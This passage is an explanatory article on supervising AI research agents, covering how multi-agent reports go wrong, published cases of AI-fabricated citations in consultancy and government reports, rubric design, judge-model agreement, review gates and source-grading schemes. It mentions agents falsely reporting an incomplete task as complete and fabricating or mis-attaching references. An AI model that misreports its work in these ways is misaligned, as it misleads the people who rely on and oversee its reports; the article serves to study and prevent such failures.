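# How organisations supervise AI research agents

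## What AI research agents do and where their reports go wrong

An AI research agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that takes a person's question, plans and runs searches, reads the results, and writes a report of several pages with references. It works through many steps without instruction at each one. Anthropic, which develops Claude, listed the most common uses of its own agent in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025): developing software (10%), professional and technical writing (8%), business growth strategies (8%), academic research and teaching material (7%), and checking facts about people, places or organisations (5%).

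Good and bad reports from the same agent can look much alike, because both have fluent prose and correctly formatted references. An organisation that receives such reports every week needs a regular way to decide which ones it can rely on, so it has to know how errors arise.

### One question, stage by stage

Anthropic described its AI research system in June 2025, and tested it with Claude Opus 4 running the research and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searching. One test was to name all the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. This is a convenient example because the answer is long, scattered across many websites and easy to get slightly wrong.

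The question goes first to a lead agent, the model that divides the task and later combines the results. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. The limit was 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the system cut off anything beyond it, so an unsaved plan could be lost partway through the job. The agent can also misread the brief at this stage. It may be unclear, for example, whether the user wants today's boards or the boards as of the last annual meeting. If the agent guesses wrong, it will accurately answer a different question, and checking each name against its source later won't reveal the mistake.

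Next the lead agent writes instructions for sub-agents, each of which carries out one part of the task, such as researching a dozen companies. More misreadings occur at this step. When Anthropic let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task.

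Three to five sub-agents then work in parallel. Each one searches, judges the results, adjusts its next query and returns a condensed answer. A sub-agent may choose a poor source, as Anthropic's early agents did when they picked content farms over academic papers. It may also misread a good one, for instance by taking a name from a company's list of former directors.

The lead agent combines the sub-agents' summaries, usually without seeing the source pages. If a sub-agent found a resignation but left it out of its summary, that finding is lost, and nothing later in the process would prompt anyone to look for it. Anthropic compares these hand-offs to the game of telephone. For some kinds of output, it recommends that sub-agents save their full work to files and pass the lead agent only a reference.

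The lead agent then decides whether to create more sub-agents, change its strategy or finish. Finishing with six companies still missing is an early stop, and if the agent also reports that the list is complete, that is a false completion. Anthropic's early versions more often had the opposite fault. They created 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. So Anthropic added instructions to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls (single uses of a search engine or other tool) for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. Such rules save money, but they can presumably also cause an early stop when a question that looks simple turns out not to be.

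Finally, a separate citation agent goes through the draft and the collected documents to find where references belong. Because the lead agent writes its answer before the sources are attached, a sentence that no document supports can look like any other at this stage, and the citation agent may give it a reference to whichever page comes closest. Anthropic writes that this step ensures every claim is properly attributed, but its account gives no error rate.

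It is hard to tell from the finished report alone which stage went wrong. Users complained to Anthropic that its agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a bad source or a broken tool until they began recording every step of a run. Running the question again does little to identify the cause, because an agent can take different steps each time, even with the same instructions.

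Research agents are expensive to run. Anthropic reports that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Most of the extra money therefore pays for more searching, and having another model review the work adds to the cost.

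These are a vendor's own measurements on mid-2025 models, and anyone applying the multiples to a newer system would need to measure them again. Anthropic found that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. The lead agent also had to wait for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. Anthropic expected to let the agents run independently eventually, but warned that this would make it harder to keep errors from spreading between them.

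### Published cases of fabricated references

Outsiders can seldom tell that an agent lost a finding or stopped too early, but they can discover that a cited book doesn't exist. The best-known public cases involve invented references of this kind. The organisations that published these documents reportedly used generative AI to help write them, and some admit it, but nothing on record shows that an autonomous research agent produced any of them. An employee with a chatbot could have made the same mistakes, so the cases are good evidence of what gets past an organisation's checks but only indirect evidence about agents.

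The best documented case is from Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first he noticed was a nonexistent book credited to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. The report also included an invented quotation from a federal judge, a worse error because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. In a letter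 of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

The A$440,000 in most accounts was the approximate price of the contract. The refund was just over A$97,000, the department told CFO Dive. A party press release, Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), gives the exact figure from a Senate hearing as A$97,587, or 22% of the price. Some press accounts confuse the price with the refund. iAfrica reported a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, but US$290,000 is the whole price in American dollars. Accounting Times' *Deloitte to refund government after using AI in $440k report* (2025) describes Deloitte as partially refunding the government "$440,000". The writers used real figures but misread what they referred to, and a checker who only looked for "440,000"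 in the source would have missed the second error.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar case in the same year, with a 526-page health workforce plan that cost Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million. The firm told Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, that AI did not write the report and only supported "a small number of research citations", and that the corrections did not change the findings. But the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's account, because replacing a citation does not repair a conclusion that was based on a nonexistent paper.

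Two further counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations and so benefits from finding many. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a May 2026 investigation that also promotes the software, examines a 44-page report that EY Canada, the Canadian firm of Ernst & Young, published on loyalty-scheme fraud. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes GPTZero's finding that 16 of the 27 citations were hallucinated, meaning that AI had apparently made them up. One of the 16 was to a 2022 McKinsey report that does not exist, and GPTZero traced the entry, word for word, to a post published six months earlier on a minor financial technology site. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity later repeated material from the EY report when GPTZero asked them about loyalty fraud. An agent that searches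 the web can therefore repeat someone else's fabrication, with a correctly formatted citation to a Big Four firm. EY withdrew the report, which it told The Indian Express had no connection with client work.

The second investigation, also published by GPTZero as *Chasing the Hallucinations*, covers an October 2025 KPMG study on customer service and AI agents. Of the study's 45 citations, GPTZero judged 5 accurate, 28 traceable to a real source but with a wrong title, author or date, and 12 too vague to trace. It also judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the passages that cited them, 7 supported them in part and 14 did not support them.

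Only 1 of the 5 accurate references led to a source that fully supported the text, compared with 6 of the 16 that GPTZero labelled hallucinations. Citation support, meaning whether the source contains what the claim asserts, is separate from whether the reference is correct. A tool that checks only the reference can therefore miss unsupported claims. KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story as evidence of AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" in that story are human employees.

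UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also called KPMG's statements about their use of AI untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, which cites the *Financial Times*. GPTZero suspects that KPMG's authors used an AI referencing tool, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. According to OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), a summary labelled "AI generated", GPTZero flagged four more reports in July 2026, all by PwC Middle East.

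Public bodies have also failed to catch such errors, though the shares are lower. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, grew suspicious of two reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, when the links did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, about 5%, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which takes the figure from *Der Spiegel*. ENISA cited human error and said it had allowed AI to make only "minor editorial revisions". In South Africa, the civil rights group Article One found at least 6 fictitious sources among the 67 in the government's draft policy on AI, about 9%, iAfrica reports. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft in April 2026. According to allAfrica's *South Africa*, he said the failure was not just a technical issue and had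 damaged the policy's credibility.

The percentages can't be used to rank these publishers, because GPTZero counted wrong titles while the German researchers started from dead links. The cases also don't give a general error rate, since each became known only because somebody went looking. A legal scholar, a local newspaper, a software vendor, a few academics and a campaign group found the errors, all after publication. Australia's Finance Department admitted that it had learned of Deloitte's errors from the media.

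### What an organisation has to decide

An operating model is an organisation's standing arrangement of criteria, checks, roles and release decisions for the agent's work. Before the first report arrives, the organisation has to decide what counts as good work and how far to trust each type of source. It also has to decide which claims (statements that can each be true or false on their own) someone will trace to their sources, and how to tell a finished report from one that stopped partway. The remaining decisions are whether a model or a person reviews the draft, how many times the draft can go back for revision, and who can approve or refuse its release.

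A written policy is not enough to keep faulty reports from going out. KPMG's spokesperson said the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources, and Deloitte said it had review processes, but the reports still went out. Neither firm's statement mentions a gate, which is a check that blocks the next step until the work passes, however good the work is in other respects. Even a crude gate, such as a rule that no report leaves until a named person has opened every source, would very likely have caught the citation to the nonexistent book.

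Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University quoted in CFO Dive, wants firms to review AI output as if an intern or a new hire had prepared it. This is sensible advice, but an organisation won't know how many errors such a review finds or how much sound work it rejects unless it measures the reviewer, the model or person who examines a draft and either accepts it or returns it with a critique.

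Of ENISA's 492 footnotes, 26 are wrong. A hypothetical reviewer flags 30 footnotes, 20 of which are wrong. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, here 20 of 26, or 77%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are real errors, here 20 of 30, or 67%. The other 10 flags are false rejections, meaning correct work that the reviewer turned down, and they amount to about 2% of the 466 sound footnotes. The reviewer misses six wrong footnotes, and any that pass every later check and reach the reader are escapes.

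Precision depends on the draft as well as the reviewer. Suppose the writing improves until only 5 of the 492 footnotes are wrong, while the reviewer's recall and 2% rate of false rejection stay the same. The reviewer will find about 4 real errors and still reject about 10 sound footnotes, so precision falls from 67% to roughly 27%. Nearly three-quarters of its flags will be requests for the writing agent to change something that was right. A manager who watched precision alone would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had got worse.

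## Writing the quality criteria

Recall and precision are meaningful only if assessors agree on what counts as an error. They will seldom disagree about whether a footnote leads to a real book, but they may well disagree about whether a report is "thorough". A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a report. It should replace words like "thorough" with statements that different assessors would apply in the same way. Anthropic used five headings for its own research system: factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. Such headings are a start, but assessors can't judge completeness consistently until someone lists what a complete answer to the particular brief would contain.

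### From a brief to criteria

Suppose a client wants to know whether an oil and gas producer has a lasting advantage over its competitors. The brief's explicit requirements are that the report cover that firm, compare it with competitors and say whether the advantage will last.

Implicit requirements are what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as recent figures in a single currency. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a report on a medical treatment, which should mention side effects even if nobody asked about them. Agents often miss these requirements. When the researchers tested three commercial research agents on *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, their set of 101 research questions with marking criteria, 45–50% of all failures involved implicit requirements or synthesis (drawing several sources together into one conclusion).

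The brief may also require the report to carry out particular analyses, not just contain particular facts. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how Chinese financial analysts answer this same question about oil and gas producers. They derived three requirements from the analysts' reports: name a capability and give figures that a reader can check, compare it with named competitors on the same measure, and explain what could preserve or erode the advantage. They then split these into nine yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report names any competitors. A report with impressive figures for only one firm passes the checks on capability but fails those on comparison, so the score shows what the report lacks.

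Finally, the criteria should list the faults that make a report unusable however good the rest is, such as a nonexistent source or a recommendation that relies on another company's accounts. Naming the shortcuts an agent is likely to take also helps. In RubricAtlas, for example, a report that compares the firm with an industry average instead of named competitors gets zero for the whole comparison.

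If the brief is ambiguous, the criteria will be too. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had two research agents propose clarifying questions about each draft task in *LiveResearchBench*, a set of 100 research tasks. Experts then resolved those questions in the final wording. This takes very little effort and could prevent misreadings, such as an agent listing last year's board members when the user wanted the current ones.

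The wording of a criterion affects how consistently a judge model, a language model that scores a report against a rubric, applies it. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between judge models and experts with macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each possible verdict and averages the scores. A macro F1 of 1 means perfect agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.20, from 0.76 to 0.56 on one agent's reports. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

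Their judge models also agreed with experts more often on yes-or-no verdicts (0.72 to 0.76) than when "partially satisfied" was an option (0.53 to 0.57). Part of that gap exists because two assessors are more likely to agree by chance when they have two options instead of three. Still, if assessors often want to answer "partly", the criterion probably contains two requirements and should be split.

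The way to find out whether two assessors would apply a rubric alike is to have them score the same few reports separately and rewrite each criterion on which they differ. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading here. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In RubricAtlas, two judge models gave the same verdict on 85.4% of checks. One answered "yes" 56% of the time and the other 48%, so by chance they would have matched on 0.56 × 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.52, or about 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.854 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.71. This is good agreement, but less impressive than the raw 85.4%.

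On disqualifying shortcuts, the same two judge models agreed 99.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.39. In nearly all the cases where they agreed, both judges found nothing wrong. Out of 25,164 chances to flag a fault, one judge flagged 262 and the other 151, and the percentages imply that they had only about 80 in common. The criteria for rare, serious faults therefore need the most careful wording. A trial on ordinary reports will hardly test that wording, so the organisation should plant a few such faults in the trial reports.

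### Fixed, expert-written and generated rubrics

A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 101 items, based on 80 professional reporting standards, to assess reports on 50 tasks. An organisation develops such a rubric once and can compare scores across subjects and over time. But fixed items can't include the subject matter of each report. They can require a report to cover its scope, but an assessor without training in physics still won't notice that a physics report has left out an important effect. *DEER* therefore adds notes for each task, in which an expert lists what an adequate report should contain.

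At the other extreme, experts write a new rubric for every question. For ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the question and its criteria, a second reviewed them and sent them back until both were satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. This produced 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per question. It took more than 2,800 hours, about 28 per question, which few organisations could justify for a single report. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and knew the field, but were not necessarily specialists.

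Perplexity, which sells a research agent, spent less time drafting criteria for its benchmark *DRACO* (2026). Its 26 specialists, who included doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the criteria with the help of a language model. A first draft typically took 45 to 60 minutes, and other experts then reviewed it. But an expert who starts from a model's suggestions may overlook what the model left out, so Sharma and colleagues did not let models draft any criteria.

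An organisation that repeatedly orders the same kind of report can spread the work of writing criteria across many reports. Wang and colleagues built RubricAtlas by having language models extract recurring questions from 3,079 Chinese financial reports and group them into 99 types of research. A single expert report typically covered 54% of the questions for its type, while three reports together covered 79% and ten covered 96%. So a manager who bases a rubric on one admired report will probably leave out about half of what other professionals would examine. Such a rubric also makes agents look better, since scoring them only on the questions from one source report raised their average by 10.5 points.

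This method requires existing expert reports, and it copies the profession's habits along with its knowledge. Analysts may repeat a question because it is customary rather than because it matters. The extraction also introduces errors. The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 297 of the links between analysts' questions and the rubric's questions and found 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% wrong.

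Fully generated rubrics cost the least per criterion. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write 44,102 criteria for 144 questions, about 300 for each. Each criterion covers one relationship between two Wikipedia articles, so a checker can trace it to a passage, but Wikipedia may link two subjects whose connection no reader needs to know about. Scores also depend on which model generates the criteria. When the team rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 instead, the average score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but an organisation that uses one company's models both to write the criteria and to do the research should check whether this raises the scores.

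A generated rubric can also guide the work. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* describes AutoSciRub, a system for scientific research agents that writes the rubric before the research starts. A model breaks the instruction into small goals, consults the relevant literature and the available data, and turns the goals into verifiable criteria. The agent works towards these criteria, then checks its draft against them and revises whatever falls short. On one benchmark the average gain was 2.08 points across three models and 2.95 points across three agent frameworks. On another it was 16.8 points, but that test covered only 20 tasks. An analysis missing from the rubric will probably be missing from the report as well, and the final check won't reveal the gap. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the rubric before the agent begins, when it is still easy to add a line.

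### What leading agents score

In ResearchRubrics, each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5, with negative weights for faults. A satisfied criterion counts in full and a partly satisfied one counts half. The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a report satisfies a criterion worth 5, partly satisfies one worth 3, misses one worth 2 and commits a fault worth −4. It scores (5 + 1.5 − 4) / 10, or 25%. In late 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7% on ResearchRubrics, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without credit for partly satisfied criteria, the scores were 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

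Perplexity took DRACO's 100 tasks from requests by its own users, choosing difficult ones where the user had seemed unhappy with the answer. Tasks have an average of 39.3 criteria, covering four dimensions: factual accuracy (20.5 criteria), breadth and depth of analysis (8.6), presentation (5.6) and citations (4.8). Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%, ahead of Gemini Deep Research at 59.0%. This ranking deserves some suspicion because Perplexity was testing its own product, although it sent a task back for revision whenever its agent scored above 90%, which would tend to lower the agent's result. The same agent scored 90.3% on presentation but only 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citations. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in LiveResearchBench, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored 81.9 for presentation and 50.8 for attaching citations to its claims.

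The newest scores, from October 2026, are no higher. Claude Opus 5.5 led the ten agents in RubricAtlas with 59.5 out of 100, followed by GLM-5.3 with 57.5, a gap too small to separate them reliably. In DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5 led 16 agents with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. The newer benchmarks have different questions and stricter or more numerous criteria, so these scores don't mean that agents have stopped improving since 2025. Benchmark designers also want hard tests, and about 45% of DRACO's tasks went back for revision because they were too easy for Perplexity's agent.

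Such scores help with choosing a product, but they don't show whether an agent is good enough for an organisation's own briefs. To find that out, the organisation needs its own test set, which can be small. Anthropic started with about 20 queries that represented real use. These were often enough to see the effect of a change, because early changes to an agent tend to make a large difference.

### How far judge models agree with experts

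Experts cannot score every draft, so most organisations will want a judge model to score some. Han and colleagues had two experts rate each of 45 reports and compared their ratings with scores from five judge models, which were given progressively more help. In the table, correlation measures how closely the judge models' scores follow the experts' ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judge models agree with one another. A value of 1 is perfect in both columns.

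| What the judge model received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judge models |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Plus broad dimensions | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Plus detailed fixed items | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Plus an expert's notes on the task | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| A second human expert, for comparison | 0.81 | – |

Detailed rubric items alone did not help. The judge models agreed with one another less than when they gave a single overall score, and their scores correlated with the experts' about as well. Adding the expert's notes did improve the results, so the judge models had lacked knowledge of the subject. This is a good argument for an organisation with limited expert time to use a short fixed rubric and a page of notes on each important brief.

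The difficulty of the criteria also affects how closely an AI judge agrees with humans. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of at most 0.76 against experts in ResearchRubrics, but 0.893 against human-reviewed verdicts in DRBench Pro. The most likely explanation is that checking whether a report mentions a particular relationship is easier than checking whether it meets an expert's broader expectation, though the two teams also collected their human verdicts differently.

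In LiveResearchBench, two judge models together matched human judgement in 98.3% of cases on presentation, 92.5% on depth of analysis, 85.9% on missing citations and 82% on contradictions within a report. The figure for coverage was 100%, but that seems to count a case as agreement if the person sided with either model. Judge models seem to do best when checking for items on a list and worst when searching a long text for contradictions.

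The evidence conflicts on how to question the judge model. Anthropic tried several judges for separate components and found that a single call, with one prompt that returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. For LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues had a judge model give a single rating on a fixed scale such as 0 to 10, and it agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once the model had judged a report good overall, it rarely searched it for errors.

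The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic's single call also used a rubric with five criteria, and it was especially effective on questions with a clear answer, such as which drug companies have the three largest research budgets, whereas the LiveResearchBench tasks are open-ended. Anthropic also published no agreement figures, so its result is best treated as a reason to try the cheaper single call first. One call may be enough for questions with known answers, but a list of yes-or-no criteria is safer for open-ended reports.

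Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Gemini 3 Pro gave Perplexity's DRACO reports 70.5%, while GPT-5.2 gave the same reports 50.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 75.5%. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, although two systems lower down changed places. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the score. An organisation that sets a pass mark of 70% should record which judge model and version it applies to, and set the mark again whenever the model changes.

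Two judge models may agree with each other but disagree with people. In the RubricAtlas audit, the first author's verdicts on 300 checks agreed with those of the two judge models at a kappa of 0.49 and 0.43, compared with 0.71 between the models. The difference is exaggerated because the sample contained extra cases on which the models had disagreed, but it is still a reason to keep some human scoring in any trial.

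### Weights and gates

Suppose an organisation weights four dimensions and has to choose between two reports. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the citation score is the share of citations that support the text.

| | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Citations | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Presentation | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
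| Weighted score | | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Report A wins even though most of its citations don't support what it says. If reports must score at least 0.9 for citations to pass, A goes back to the writing agent and B moves on.

Changing the weights could also reverse the choice. With a citation weight of 0.25 and the other weights reduced in proportion, B would win by 0.80 to 0.78. But an average always lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. With the original weights and a pass mark of 0.80, a report with no supported citations would pass if it were perfect in everything else. Weights suit qualities that a reader would trade off against each other, such as detail and clarity, but a gate is better for faults that no reader would accept.

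Published rubrics only partly prevent a report from offsetting a serious failure with points earned elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues label criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 as mandatory but add them into the same total as the rest. They point out that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish. DRACO deducts up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice, which would cancel most or all of the points a report could earn. In other fields its penalties are typically 10 to 25 points, and a good report can lose that many and still score well.

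Gates sometimes stop good reports, because measurement is never exact. Suppose 36 of a report's 40 citations are sound, so the report just meets the 0.9 minimum. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 2% of sound citations, as in the earlier footnote example, has about a 52% chance of rejecting at least one of the 36 if its mistakes are independent. Even if the reviewer catches all four bad citations, the report will fail about half the time. A person should look at the disputed citations before a near miss counts as a failure. Errors also add up across gates. If each of five independent gates wrongly stopped 5% of good reports, together they would stop 23%.

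A minimum share also gives every citation equal weight. Report B's 0.95 would mean two unsupported citations out of 40, and the main recommendation could depend on one of them. A second gate should therefore require support for every claim the conclusion depends on.

### Reports that meet every criterion and still argue badly

A report on the oil and gas producer could pass every content check by naming a capability, comparing it with named competitors on the same measure and discussing what might erode it, yet still conclude that the firm is ahead when the report's own figures show it behind. The RubricAtlas completeness score doesn't cover whether facts or reasoning are correct, and many ordinary checklists have the same gap with no mention of it.

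Criteria that only check whether a report contains something can miss shallow analysis, and agents' results suggest that this happens in practice. In LiveResearchBench, Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage score of 17 systems, at 89.3, but in side-by-side comparisons of analytical depth it barely beat a system that scored 65.3 for coverage. Adding more criteria of the same kind would not fix this, because they too would only check that something is present.

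Wang and colleagues respond by assessing the validity of arguments separately from completeness. They gave two judge models ten general rules about faults in facts, evidence and reasoning, but the judges agreed poorly. The median kappa across the rules was 0.16, and the highest, for the rule on calculations, was 0.29. For the rule on whether a report had kept its sources' qualifications, one judge model flagged 341 passages grouped by question and the other flagged 25, with only 8 in common. The judge models ran with different amounts of reasoning, which may account for some of the disagreement. But the rules also had the same problem as the word "thorough", because they used words like "overstated" without saying how much overstatement is too much.

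A separate assessment is sound in principle, but a judge model with general rules can't yet be trusted to carry it out, and its verdict should not decide whether a report is accepted. Side-by-side comparison works better, as the 92.5% agreement on depth in LiveResearchBench indicates, but it shows only which of two reports is stronger, and both may be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest questions specific to the brief, such as whether a growth forecast follows from its stated inputs, though nobody has yet validated these either. Until someone does, a person who knows the subject should answer one or two such questions for each report. The organisation should record the answers separately so that a high score for completeness can't outweigh them.

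## Deciding how much weight each source gets

An agent needs more than a rubric asking for "good sources" to decide how much weight to give an annual report, a news story and an industry blog. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early agents consistently chose content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped, but Anthropic gave no figures for the improvement.

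An evidence rule is an organisation's written guidance on how much weight an AI research agent should give each source. It has to state which kinds of source can support which kinds of claim, how recent a source must be, when the agent needs a second one, and what the agent should do when sources disagree.

### What the rule has to settle

The rule should start from the claim, because the same source can be good evidence for one claim and bad for another. A company's website shows what the company promises, but it is poor evidence that the company delivers. KPMG's study was a weak source for how UBS and Transport for London use AI, since those organisations could speak for themselves and later disputed its account. An organisation could begin with a table like this one and adapt the entries to its own work.

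| Claim | What can support it alone | How recent | When to find a second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on a company's board | The company's latest filing or its own board page | After the last annual meeting, plus a search for later resignations | If the filing and the page differ |
| What a law requires | The official text | The version in force on the date in the brief | If lawyers dispute the wording |
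| How a producer's costs compare with its competitors' | Each firm's audited accounts | The same financial year for every firm | If the firms define costs differently |
| Whether a treatment works | A systematic review, which collects and assesses all the trials on a question | Plus a search for trials since the review | Always, if the evidence is a single trial |

An article published this week may quote a figure from three years ago, so the agent should record the date the figure refers to as well as the publication date. How old a source can be depends on how quickly the fact can change, so a company's board membership needs a more recent source than a solvent's boiling point.

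A claim needs a second source, regardless of its row in the table, if it would surprise an expert, if its source gains when readers believe it, or if the report's conclusion depends on it. Checking that the cited page supports the sentence is a separate step.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long had to use sources they could not fully trust. The Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, gives each item a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. In *Admiralty Scale*, a version for use in software, the letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for sources whose reliability cannot be judged. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged. A forum post by Dragos reproduces the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard, in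 which an A source is "tried and trusted" and a B source has been successful in the past but still leaves some doubt.

Separate grades are useful because the reliability of a source doesn't always match the quality of its information. A respected news agency might report a rumour that the agency itself doubts (B4), and an unreliable forum might host a claim that several court documents confirm (E1). A single score would hide this mismatch. The grades F and 6 also distinguish unknown sources from bad ones, which matters for an agent that is seeing most websites for the first time.

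HMRC, the British tax authority, uses a variant with five grades on each scale. Its *National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)* grades information 2 if the source knows it personally and 3 if the source doesn't but something else corroborates it. A research agent could distinguish a company's filing from a newspaper's account of it in the same way. According to HMRC, the model also lets people evaluate intelligence correctly when they don't know the original source. A lead agent that works from summaries is in a similar position, so sub-agents should attach a grade to each finding they pass on. They should write the grade in words, because E means "unreliable" in the NATO version and "untested source" in HMRC's.

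The code has three weaknesses for this purpose. Its letter grade depends on a source's track record, which most websites an agent finds don't have, so an honest agent would give nearly everything an F. Each source also gets a single letter across all subjects, although a medical site that is excellent on drug doses may be useless on share prices. And the scales don't specify how to use a grade, so an organisation still has to decide whether a C3 can support a sentence, a recommendation or nothing.

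### GRADE's levels of certainty

Medical reviewers more often grade a body of evidence than a single source. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in the current short version of GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies of treatments usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the level if, for example, the trials were badly run, their results conflict, the estimate is too imprecise or unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise it when rigorous non-randomised studies find a large effect, or an effect that grows with the dose.

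Reviewers also have to decide what their certainty rating is about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers this step together with imprecision. Reviewers may be highly certain that a drug has some effect and much less certain that the effect is large enough for patients to notice. They also rate each outcome separately, so they can be confident about pain relief and unsure about rare side effects. The summary tables described in HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a health information forum's notes on the series, list the certainty of the evidence for each outcome.

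A research agent could copy two of these habits by rating each important claim instead of the whole report and writing down the reason each time it lowers a rating. It can't copy the starting levels outside medicine, because GRADE is for comparing ways of caring for patients (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). Randomised trials can't establish who sits on a board, and GRADE has no starting level for a statute or a set of accounts. GRADE also assumes that someone has already searched the literature systematically, which an agent that stopped early has not done.

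### How models treat sources without a rule

Models weigh a claim partly by the kind of source it comes from, even without instructions to do so. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or organisation, and had to pick an answer. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probability of each answer moved. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders. Overall, the models favoured government bodies most and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

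This is a sensible default for many questions, but most of an agent's choices are between sources of the same kind, and models do much worse at those. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct one. The 132 sites were real, and varied in popularity and in their reliability ratings from outside organisations.

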